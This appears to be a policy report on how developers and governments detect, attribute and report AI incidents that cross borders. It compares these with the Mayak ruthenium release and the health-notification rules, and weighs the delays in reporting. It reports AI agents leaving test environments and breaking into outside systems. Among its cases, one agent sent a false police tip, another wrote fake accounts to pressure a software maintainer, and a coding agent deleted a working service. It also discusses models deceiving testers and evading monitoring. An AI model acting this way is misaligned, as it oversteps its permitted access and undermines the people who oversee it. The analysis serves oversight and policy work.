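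On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit is about the attack itself, but it gives any developer's lawyers a reason to review the next admission carefully before the company releases it.

The Hugging Face incident may not have been cross-border, since the company is usually described as American. It is included here because it prompted the review that uncovered the Australian incident.

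### Other companies' agents

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. It said it had contacted them but did not name them (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Irregular, the security company that ran Meta's test, said it involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed.

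Google was slower. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, and Hashim writes that Google discovered this in July. Google told the public on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. It is unclear when Google told the three companies, so it may have warned them promptly in private.

In Canada, a third party reported the incident. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found signs that AI agents had made crude attempts to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, 123 days after the first attempt. Transluce said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. The government found no sign that the agents had got in.

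Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have notified the government of a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic's record offers little evidence to test this claim. On 18 July one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October, but Ortutay's timeline does not say when the company found out, so it can't be used to judge how quickly Anthropic acted.

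The British case is different because the government's own staff were running the test, so it did not have to wait for a company to report the incident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and some safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. PBS apparently mentions this incident in a list of recent AI hacking events. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which said that no harm had resulted, and Anthropic published its own assessment. The institute still took about three months to publish a full account, though it may have told the maintainer much earlier.

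### Misuse by outsiders

Most of the incidents so far arose while a developer or a government institute was testing or training a model. On 13 November 2025, however, Anthropic publicly reported a spying campaign in which people outside the company used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

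Victims began hearing from Anthropic within days of the discovery, while Services Australia waited at least 29 days to hear from OpenAI. The difference may reflect what each company had to report more than the companies themselves. Anthropic was reporting someone else's wrongdoing and could present itself as the firm that had caught it, whereas OpenAI had to admit its own failure. In the model of reporting costs, *c* was lower for Anthropic and *b* was probably higher.

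This is also the only one of these cases that allegedly involved a rival government. That government was accused of the espionage, so nobody would expect it to notify the targets. If Washington had raised the campaign on an incident channel, it would have been making an accusation, and Beijing could have ended the conversation by denying it.

Another case of misuse became public in February 2026, when the firm Gambit Security described how a hacker had used Claude to attack several Mexican government agencies. Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts, according to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*. It is unclear when the Mexican government learned of the attacks, or from whom.

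### Comparing the delays

The table gives delays from the event in brackets where the dates allow it. Many dates are unclear.

| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Notice to victim | Notice to US government | Notice to other governments | Notice to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | By mid-September 2025 | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Unclear; Anthropic mentions "authorities" | Unclear | 13 November 2025 |
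| Google, three companies | May 2026 | July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 18 September (about 4 months) |
| Canadian archive | 28 May and 9 June 2026 | Unclear | 28 September, from Transluce (123 days) | Unclear | Canada, 28 September | 28 September (123 days) |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026, Canberra time | By 12 August | 10 September (83 days) | Unclear | Australia, 10 September | 24 September (97 days) |
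| Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | By 21 July | Victim found it, week of 13 July | FBI, date unclear | Unclear | 16 July, from Hugging Face (7 days) |
| UK institute's test | July 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | UK government ran the test | By October (up to 3 months) |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Unclear | By 30 July 2026 | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July |
| Meta, one company | Unclear | By 5 August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |

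The 83-day Medicare delay is close to the 87 days between the first known SARS case and China's first report, and much longer than the median of 32 days between the start of an outbreak and its first public mention. But doctors in 2002 faced an unknown disease, while OpenAI had records of what its model had done and took 54 days to look at them.

Better monitoring could greatly shorten that part of the delay. OpenAI says its current systems would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review, according to Smalley and Greig. It has also cut off live internet access in those research environments, and Kwon said it would now notify affected parties immediately. However, these are promises a company made after an embarrassment, and they cover only one developer.

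The column for the US government is nearly empty. It is unclear whether OpenAI told American officials about the Medicare access before or after it told Australia, or whether those officials learned of it from Albanese. The US government can warn China only about incidents it knows of. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the US AI transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events.

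OpenAI could write to Services Australia directly because the United States and Australia are on friendly terms and the agency had an address for such messages. An American company whose agent had got into a Chinese ministry's systems would have to consider whether writing to the Chinese government might break American law, anger the US government or expose its staff in China to arrest. It would probably ask the US government first, and the message would then pass through another set of offices before it left the country.

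### A Chinese view

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for closer contact between the two governments. Xiao Qian, the second-in-command at an international security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote it on 3 September, before the Medicare breach was public or the two presidents had agreed on a channel. Like several American analysts, Xiao worries that a distrustful government could mistake an AI failure for an attack.

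Xiao points out that an open-source Chinese model, made by Z.ai, helped to contain OpenAI's agents, and takes this to show the importance of international cooperation. This is weak evidence, because anyone can download an open-source model and Hugging Face needed no help or permission from Beijing to use it.

Governments have the authority to manage a crisis, but the people who understand advanced AI mostly work in companies, universities and specialist safety groups. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap". The Australian government faced it in September, when it needed a briefing from OpenAI before it could be confident about what had happened on its own website.

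Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building up from there. The Medicare case partly supports this. If OpenAI had emailed a named official with the right authority, the message might have reached the prime minister's office the same day, saving about nine of the 97 days. But a contact point would not have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI wrote. Contact points would help most in a case like Hugging Face, where the victim already knew of the intrusion and needed to find out quickly who was behind it.

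Xiao also describes how news of AI problems has travelled between the two countries without such contacts. China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao lists this among the reciprocal actions that have deepened distrust. If the flaw was real, a private message to Anthropic might have got it fixed, and Americans would have found the message harder to dismiss as a political move.

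### A weak sample

The table contains only eight incidents, and they are not independent. Hugging Face's detection of an intrusion led OpenAI to review its old runs, and that review led it to the Australian websites. Anthropic's search also followed the Hugging Face attack, and Meta's case came from the same faulty test setup as Anthropic's. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder in July, several of the other incidents might still be unknown. The cluster in the summer of 2026 could therefore reflect an increase in searching as much as an increase in incidents.

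The list leaves out any incidents that were not discovered or reported, and there are signs that it is incomplete. OpenAI is extending its review back to November 2025. Transluce reported activity by suspected OpenAI agents between 6 March and 16 September 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) mentions further cases in which AI agents read confidential files at Indian companies during testing. Hashim thinks there could be dozens more.

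The developers in the table are all American, but this is weak evidence about how often Chinese models misbehave. American companies have been searching their records under pressure from victims, journalists and outside researchers. Chinese companies may have had fewer incidents, searched less thoroughly, or kept quiet about what they found.

None of the accidents was an AI emergency. The agents took some files and statistics, and no injuries have been reported. A developer that caused a blackout might call its government within minutes because it needed help. But it might also disclose less, because it would face far greater penalties than OpenAI did over a set of health statistics.

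The largest gap is the lack of any known case of one rival government telling another about an AI incident. OpenAI had good reason to stay on good terms with Australia, an American ally that wants AI companies to invest there, but still took four weeks to send an email about something it already knew.

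## Could outsiders detect an AI emergency that a government kept quiet?

A government that considers staying silent has to guess *p*, the chance that others will find out anyway. Evidence of nuclear accidents and epidemics often crosses borders. Wind carried fallout from Chernobyl to Sweden in about two days, and an infected doctor took SARS to Hong Kong. Outsiders can often recognise the evidence, because a laboratory can tell reactor fallout from natural radiation and a hospital can test a sick traveller for a known virus.

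Outsiders who notice an event must also work out where it came from, and the government responsible may still deny it. All of this happened with a radioactive cloud that crossed Europe in 2017.

### The ruthenium cloud

On 2 October 2017, an Italian laboratory told an informal network of European radiation laboratories that it had found ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel, in the air over Milan. Laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway reported it the same day. The amounts were harmless but stood out because the air normally contains none, as Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) explain in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*.

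On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for measurements and possible sources. None reported an accident. Masson and colleagues gathered more than 1,100 measurements of ruthenium in the air and about 200 of ruthenium on the ground, and used them to test the possible explanations:

- **A reactor accident** would have released many other radioactive substances, which the air filters did not contain.
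- **Medical sources** are far too weak. The release was about 250 trillion becquerels, so it would have taken at least 25 million of the ruthenium sources that doctors use to treat eye tumours.
- **A satellite burning up** would have left more ruthenium at high altitude, but mountain stations measured less than stations in the lowlands.
- **A source in Romania** seemed possible because the highest readings came from there. But the cloud was already wide enough to reach many Romanian stations at once, and it was moving west.

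Weather data suggested that the ruthenium came from the southern Urals. Air that reached a station in southern Romania on 30 September had passed close to Mayak on 25 or 26 September. Mayak is the Russian nuclear complex where a waste tank exploded in 1957. It reprocesses used nuclear fuel, which would explain a release of ruthenium alone.

The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 also indicated how recently the fuel had left the reactor. Ruthenium-103 decays much faster, so the ratio halves about every 44 days after the fuel is removed. The measured ratio implied that the fuel had come out only about 18 months earlier, whereas reprocessing plants normally wait three years or more. Mayak may have had a reason to process fuel early. It was the only potential supplier of an unusually strong cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have been easier to produce from fresher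 fuel.

A year later, *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) examined the non-radioactive ruthenium in an air filter from Vienna. Its isotope ratios matched used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, not the production of plutonium for weapons. Scientists could therefore infer a good deal about what had probably gone wrong at the plant without ever entering it.

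Russia's weather service reported "extremely high pollution" near Mayak in November 2017, but Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied any incident, according to *Russia denies nuclear accident after radioactive pollution* (2017). A Russian institute then convened an international commission, which agreed on the release's rough size but not its source. After Masson and colleagues published their study, Rosatom still said there had been "no reportable events" at its plants, according to The Week's *Russia refutes report that nuclear accident caused 2017 radiation cloud* (2019).

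Russian scientists raised one serious objection, arguing that if Mayak were the source, the soil around it would be enormously contaminated. A French organisation took eight soil samples, none closer than 16 kilometres to Mayak, and found abnormal levels in only one. Masson and colleagues reply that so few samples could easily have missed the fallout, and that scientists do not understand well how ruthenium settles.

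Measurements at the plant could have settled whether the ruthenium-106 came from there. European regulators asked for them and received no positive answer, according to *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by their joint group, ENSREG. NEI Magazine reported that the IAEA said it could not draw conclusions about the location "without factual reporting from a State of the origin". A government can therefore prevent an official finding against it just by not reporting.

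Even if Mayak was the source, the release may have posed too little danger to other countries to trigger the Early Notification Convention. The cloud is still a useful test of detection. Laboratories noticed it about a week after the release, and scientists published the full case that Mayak was the source 22 months later.

### What AI incidents leave behind

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) suggests separating detection during development from detection "in the wild". The difference matters even more to a foreign government, which has no access to the developer's records. The table divides incidents further, but its entries are judgements because there are few public cases to check them against.

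| Event | Trace | Who could see it | How soon | Proof of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour inside a laboratory | The developer's logs and test results | Staff, contractors, spies | Perhaps never | Only from leaked records, which the developer could dispute |
| Theft of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | Unusual outgoing data; later, a copy in use | The developer, its cloud provider, the thief | Days to years | Possible for the copy, harder for the thief |
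| AI system acting on foreign networks | Victims' logs, altered files, network traffic | Victims, security firms, cloud companies | Days, if someone is looking | Possible for the developer, rarely for the intent |
| Misuse by a third party | Victims' logs, customers' account records | Victims, the developer | Days to months | Good for the account, weaker for the person behind it |

A model that deceives its testers uses the same chips and electricity as one that behaves well, so people outside the laboratory have nothing to measure. Theft is also hard to detect, since the thief has no reason to announce it. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 interviews with specialists to rate twelve kinds of outside evidence that an AI system had escaped human control. They consider looking for models that copy themselves or make unexpected connections valuable,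 but difficult without a regulator's access to private data.

Bollinger and colleagues expect theft of model weights to matter less as AI performance comes to depend more on computing power during use, because a thief would also need many chips to run the model well. This is less reassuring when the thief is a rival government with its own data centres. That government also wouldn't need a warning about the theft, because it would already know.

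An AI agent on a foreign network leaves evidence on the victim's computers, but someone has to notice it. OpenAI said in an email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, that its model had created a small test file on the Medicare server. The agency had not noticed. An AI intrusion is harder to spot than ruthenium in clean air because it arrives among many ordinary hacking attempts.

Outsiders can sometimes see the damage from an AI emergency without knowing that AI caused it. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that received a routine task in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild a working system, which took a service down for 13 hours. Customers can notice such an outage without knowing its cause. A foreign government might similarly see a blackout on satellite images and assume that equipment had failed.

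Misuse differs because the developer may see it before the victims do. Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign in its own account records. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, the model's developer would have had no such records.

AI also has no equivalent of the European network of radiation laboratories, which began with five countries in the mid-1980s and now covers 22. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body independent of developers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already runs a small project that searches publicly shared conversations with AI systems for signs of deception and other worrying conduct. The project has documented hundreds of incidents, but it covers only what users post about the systems they use.

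### Monitoring computing power

Most research on how countries could check each other's AI work focuses on monitoring computing power. Such monitoring could reveal a hidden data centre or a large training run, but it would seldom reveal an incident.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) find that satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. This estimate rests on one test, in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Large sites are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, whereas a site with 100 such chips fits in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. If a government is actively hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

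Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling draw about as much power as 20 American households, day and night. Investigators could rule out homes and would usually notice a site with its own meter. If the chips shared a meter with a large factory, someone would have to inspect the building.

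A Canadian utility used similar measurements to cut electricity theft by cannabis growers by more than 80 percent. But the utility was examining its own grid, and neither the United States nor China is likely to give the other access to such data without a far-reaching treaty.

None of this would have exposed the incidents of 2026. OpenAI was known to use large data centres, but nobody could have told from a satellite image or an electricity meter that its agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

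Some proposals go further and examine what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check whether a country is following rules on AI:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
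- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work could begin soon, but the technical methods need much more development. Baker and colleagues designed the scheme for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. They acknowledge that smaller uses could go undetected within the power sensors' margin of error and might involve too few people for anyone to talk. An escaped agent could be one of these smaller uses. The chip features and interception devices might detect it, but only in data centres where the rival had agreed to install them.

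Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that an agreement to detect and respond to dangerous AI computations could not be verified today, and only "maybe" after five years of serious effort. They think countries could verify rules for AI in data centres after the same effort.

AI emergencies are hard to detect from outside partly because a detector needs extensive access to the computations it monitors. Radiation monitors in Sweden could detect an accident in Ukraine, but an AI detector would have to be inside the rival's data centres. Harack and colleagues say discussion of AI emergencies is in its infancy, so their ratings are rough guides.

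Domestic rules do not yet make up for this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 127 records of AI prohibitions and found that 56 percent did not mention who would notice a breach.

### Leaks

People may reveal an emergency that instruments can't detect. The Soviet government hid the 1957 Mayak explosion for decades, partly because it owned the plant and controlled the press. American AI companies are private businesses whose staff change jobs and talk to journalists. They also rely on contractors, cloud providers and outside testers, any of whom might learn of an incident. If an AI agent reaches other organisations, the victims have their own logs and may hire a security firm to examine them.

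The incidents of 2026 give this argument some support, since a victim, an outside research lab and a newspaper each helped reveal some of them. Intelligence services also have reason to spy on rival AI developers, and could discover an incident while looking for something else.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also relies partly on leaks. It would forbid retaliation against people who report dangerous AI activities and allow inspections of suspected sites based on credible information.

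A leak becomes much more likely as more people know about the emergency. Suppose each person has an independent 1 percent chance of talking in a given month. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. With 500 people, it is 99 percent. People don't decide independently, since a government order might silence all of them at once. But the calculation suggests that a problem known only to one research team could stay secret much longer than one that required a company-wide response.

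Leaks can also be slow. No leak forced OpenAI to disclose its incident in the four weeks before it emailed Australia, and Google's incidents stayed out of the news for about two months after Google discovered them. So a government that expected a secret to come out eventually might still be tempted to wait another week.

Leaks would probably be less common in China, where an engineer who exposed a failure at a leading AI company would run greater personal risks. They would still be possible. Notices sent to hospitals across Wuhan leaked within hours, though far fewer people might know of a failed AI test.

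### Doubts about origin

Suppose the Chinese port notices an intruder and suspects it is an AI agent. Investigators would want to know which model it was, who was running it and whether anyone had sent it on purpose, and each of these is harder to find out than the one before.

The intruder's habits might identify the model. Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing agents' preferred websites, language quirks and choice of cloud provider, though they rate the feasibility and value of this evidence as medium. As in the Canadian case, a resemblance may not be enough to name the developer with confidence. If anyone can download the model, identifying it does little to establish who was using it.

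Digital evidence is also easier to falsify than physical evidence. An intruder can delete logs, work through computers in other countries or imitate someone else's methods, whereas nobody at Mayak could alter the isotopes in a filter in Vienna. The best evidence of what an agent did is often in the developer's own records, and the party under suspicion decides whether to let outsiders examine them, as with the soil at Mayak.

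Intent is even harder to establish. Specialists told Bollinger and colleagues to look for agents that do much more than a task requires, or that use very sophisticated methods for a trivial purpose. The Medicare agent fits this description fairly well, since it broke into a government server while researching spending on skin medicines. But Australia learned what the agent's assignment was from OpenAI. The port would see the break-in but not the assignment. A spy agency that knew about this test could also disguise its work as an agent's blunder.

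A rival may not need proof, however, because governments can retaliate on a strong suspicion. It is therefore more useful to define *p* as the chance that the rival notices the event and becomes convinced enough to act. If the port has an 80 percent chance of noticing the agent and Beijing then has a 50 percent chance of tracing it convincingly to the United States, *p* is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40, which is above the 0.25 at which the earlier model predicted a warning about an intrusion into a rival's network. If the chance of tracing it falls to 30 percent, *p* is 0.24 and the model predicts no warning.

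When an AI incident is hard to trace to its source, a government is under less pressure to send a warning, just when the recipient most needs one. But Beijing could also more easily mistake an accident for an attack, or blame Washington for somebody else's AI agent, so a government might have reason to explain itself even if it doubted that anyone could prove it was responsible.

### Comparison with a radioactive plume

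The AI emergency most like a radioactive plume is an agent that disrupts foreign networks. It crosses a border and causes effects that the other country can observe for itself, so a government would be unwise to count on keeping it quiet. An agent that copies a few files is much less like a plume, because the victim may never check for an intrusion.

Misuse by a third party can also harm people abroad, but its discovery puts less pressure on the developer's home government. That government may know no more than the victims do, and it can truthfully say it did not order the attack. Stolen weights are more like a stolen radioactive source, which is hard to find until somebody uses it and may then turn up far from where it disappeared.

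Dangerous AI behaviour that stays inside a laboratory releases nothing that other countries could detect the way they detect a radioactive plume. Its nearest nuclear equivalent is a near miss that states need not report. Yet a rival training similar models might have the same problem without knowing it, so a warning at that stage could prevent an emergency. Without a leak or successful spying, the rival would receive that warning only if the other government chose to send it.

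## Who decides that an AI event is an emergency?

A government can warn a rival about an AI event only after an official decides it is serious enough to report. The evidence is often ambiguous, so two honest officials may decide differently, and one who would rather stay silent can use the ambiguity to justify not reporting. Health officials follow a flowchart that leaves them less discretion, while nuclear officials have to interpret an undefined phrase.

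### The health flowchart

The flowchart is in Annex 2 of the IHR. When national officials learn of an event that might concern other countries, they go through these steps:

1. They check whether it involves smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. Their government must report even a single case of these four diseases, whatever the context, as WHO's *ihr brief 2* explains.
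2. If it involves cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola or another listed disease that can spread quickly between countries, they must go on to four questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause.
3. They ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.
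4. If they answer yes to any two questions, their government must notify the WHO. If not, they reassess when they learn more.

Officials don't need to know an event's cause to apply the four criteria. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had a cluster of pneumonia cases they could not explain, which arguably met the first two criteria before anyone knew whether the disease passed between people. The 2024 amendments, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, name clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause. SARS similarly joined the always-notify list after the 2003 outbreak. Because lists tend to cover the kinds of disaster that have already happened, the four criteria are needed to identify new ones.

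The question about travel and trade makes likely restrictions by other countries a reason to report an event, although a government with something to lose could see them as a reason to hide it.

### How consistently officials use it

Users of the flowchart often reach different answers, even though it looks mechanical. In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 142 national focal points (the offices that deal with the WHO under the IHR) assessed ten invented events in 2009 and 2010. For six events, 76 to 91 percent said that a country should notify the WHO. For the other four, only 54 to 60 percent gave the most common answer.

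Seven experts judged the same events as the focal points. A median of 82 percent of focal points agreed with the experts when the experts considered an event notifiable, but only 51 percent agreed when they did not, so the focal points leaned towards notifying. Many focal points also departed from the flowchart, and 64 percent broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once.

One of the survey's invented events was a case of wild polio, which is on the always-notify list, so officials must report it without asking any of the four questions. No event drew more than 91 percent agreement, so at least 9 percent of the focal points failed to say that the polio case required notification. They had to answer the four questions anyway in the survey, which may have confused some of them.

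Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the flowchart on 175 real events, such as new pathogens and new forms of drug resistance. An investigator answered its four questions using only the information available at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight that 46 of the events had been of international concern. The flowchart flagged 44 of these, but also 80 of the other 129, so only about a third of the notifications would have been warranted. Edelstein and colleagues think this is reasonable while the number of reports stays low, because missing a dangerous outbreak is much worse than sending a needless report.

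The number did stay low. A WHO audit from the period, quoted by Haustein and colleagues, found that focal points were "not yet a major source of early information". Officials who lean towards notifying when surveyed evidently don't notify much in practice. Haustein and colleagues suspect that the obstacles include weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic worries.

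*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), a survey of 133 focal points from the same period, found some of these obstacles. Although 89 percent considered the 24-hour deadline reasonable, 40 percent needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify. Thirty-one percent feared that contacting a neighbouring country early would needlessly alarm its government. Many also lacked the information to make a judgement. Almost all could get data on new types of influenza, but only 29 percent could get data on radioactive spills, and 17 percent received surveillance data from national security agencies. An office that had to classify AI events would have a similar problem if companies and security agencies did not share their records.

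### Nuclear significance and the INES scale

Under the Early Notification Convention, a government must decide whether a release "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, without a numerical threshold or checklist. Rosatom said of the 2017 ruthenium cloud that there had been "no reportable events". The standard is so vague that this could be true even if one of Rosatom's plants had released the ruthenium.

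Nuclear officials have a detailed severity scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which dates from 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. The country where the event happened chooses the rating, based on the harm to people and the environment, the damage inside the facility, and how many layers of safety protection failed. A near miss can therefore receive a low rating even if nothing leaked. But Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that governments use INES to inform the public, and that a rating does not trigger the duty to notify.

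The Fukushima accident shows why a severity rating would make a poor trigger for notification. Japan rated the accident 4 on 12 March 2011, 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April, so a government that waited for a settled rating would have been a month late. Severity is also a poor guide to the danger abroad, which was small even in this level 7 accident. A test based on cross-border effects suits notification better than one based on overall severity, even if the treaty's version is too vague.

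### Experts divided over the same facts

Experts can disagree even when they have the same evidence. On 22 and 23 January 2020, a WHO committee of outside specialists considered whether the new coronavirus was a public health emergency of international concern. The members knew that the virus was spreading between people, that there were more than 500 confirmed cases, and that travellers had carried it to other countries. Their chair, Didier Houssin, said they had split almost equally. Those against a declaration pointed to the small number of cases abroad and to China's efforts to contain the virus.

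Several members also objected to having only two options, and the committee suggested that the WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. It met again on 30 January, when China had more than 7,700 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had also reported cases. This time it advised declaring an emergency, and the director-general did so that day. The 2024 amendments created a "pandemic emergency", but this level is above the existing one, so it would not have helped the divided committee.

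The split delayed the declaration by a week but not the first warning, because China had already given the WHO information on 3 January. Under the health rules, a government must first report anything that *may* be an emergency, and the WHO then decides whether it is one. Bessent described the US-China incident channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to "serious" incidents. That wording risks combining the two steps. If American officials had to agree that an incident was serious before they called Beijing, and their advisers split evenly, the call would be delayed.

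### Definitions of a reportable AI event

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. The main disagreement is over whether harm must already have happened.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology, defines a "serious incident" by its results. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

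- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary EU code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, when a developer thinks it reasonably likely that its model was involved.

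SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The second and third are unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if they cause death or injury. The fourth, which is the only one that requires no actual harm, is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

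The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has tried to standardise the vocabulary. It uses AI *incident* for something that has caused actual harm and AI *hazard* for something that could plausibly lead to an incident. It classes near misses as hazards because its experts could not reliably distinguish them from other harmless events, according to Gomez and colleagues. Wei and Heim, however, count near misses as incidents.

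In their IAPS proposal for a channel to China, Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident much more narrowly, as a discrete event serious enough to be an AI emergency. They exclude gradual problems, such as a slow decline in a model's performance, because an emergency call would not help with those. An official who read "AI incidents" in China's September list of outcomes could therefore take it to mean anything from a near miss to a disaster.

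American and Chinese officials also work under different laws. Wei and Heim note that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. In China that can include political speech, which the US government would not want to treat as a safety incident. The two governments may agree more on emergencies. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh.

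### An eight-part test for AI

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed attempt so far to do for AI what Annex 2 does for disease. They compared the EU and California rules with reporting systems for epidemics, nuclear accidents, aviation, banking and other fields, and built a flowchart from eight criteria:

1. Was AI a cause? If this is uncertain, the incident stays under consideration while investigators learn more.
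2. Is the system within scope? The framework excludes no field, including the military.
3. Did a model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did the weights of a dangerous model leave the developer's control, or did an AI system evade that control? Any of these means immediate escalation.
4. Is the event part of a pattern? If so, assess the related events together.
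5. Has harm of a recognised type reached the top two levels of a five-level severity scale?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain the incident or respond to its spread?
7. Will irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others that they need to deal with together?
8. Did a near miss or hazard reveal a danger that other developers or countries may share?

The result is an escalation to mobilise an international response, an alert to offer information or help, or no action. A near miss under the eighth criterion leads only to an alert.

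The team tried the framework on ten documented incidents, chosen to cover a wide range. For each, they asked whether the framework would have triggered an escalation, at which step, and what evidence would have been available at the time. They then changed some of the facts to see when the result would change.

This trial is useful, but it is a weak test of the framework. The people who designed the framework also applied it, so the trial shows little about whether officials in two countries would agree, which Haustein and colleagues measured for disease. The incidents also came from a public database that mostly leaves out events without actual harm, and a rival would be least likely to learn of those events without being notified.

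When a law requires proof of harm, developers may have nothing to report until it is too late. Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The developer may detect the copying as it happens but can't see what the thieves do next, and a hospital they attack three months later may never learn which model they used. Under SB 53, the theft is not a critical safety incident unless it causes death or injury, and by then other countries have lost three months they could have spent repairing their systems. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, therefore argue that certain events should trigger an escalation before anyone confirms harm.

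Gomez and colleagues found two other weaknesses in existing rules. One is that both laws treat each incident separately. A Russian disinformation network known as Pravda publishes about 3.6 million articles a year, and major AI chatbots have repeated its stories as fact. No single chatbot answer would count as a serious incident. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the campaign, which nothing in the developers' own systems had revealed. EU rules for banks offer a partial model because they require a bank to add together computer failures that have the same apparent cause over six months.

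Officials also can't easily tell during an emergency whether an event fits some legal categories. A court may take years to establish a breach of fundamental rights. The same banking rules use thresholds that staff can measure, such as whether a failure has affected more than 100,000 clients or lasted more than 24 hours. But developers may not know how many people an escaped AI agent has affected, so they could not always tell whether it had crossed a numerical threshold.

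The framework also lets each user set its own thresholds, to allow for different attitudes to risk. This makes sense for a common reference point, but two rivals could follow the same flowchart in good faith with different thresholds and disagree about whether an event is an emergency.

### One escape, several answers

Suppose an American developer reviews its records and finds that an AI agent spent 40 minutes outside its test environment before the test ended. The agent connected to several outside computers, including one at the Chinese port from the earlier example. The developer knows of no damage, but it can't inspect those computers. The table applies each definition to these facts, without considering which companies each law covers.

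| Definition | Reportable? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Discovery of serious harm |
| EU code of practice | Possibly | Whether the agent probably caused a serious security breach |
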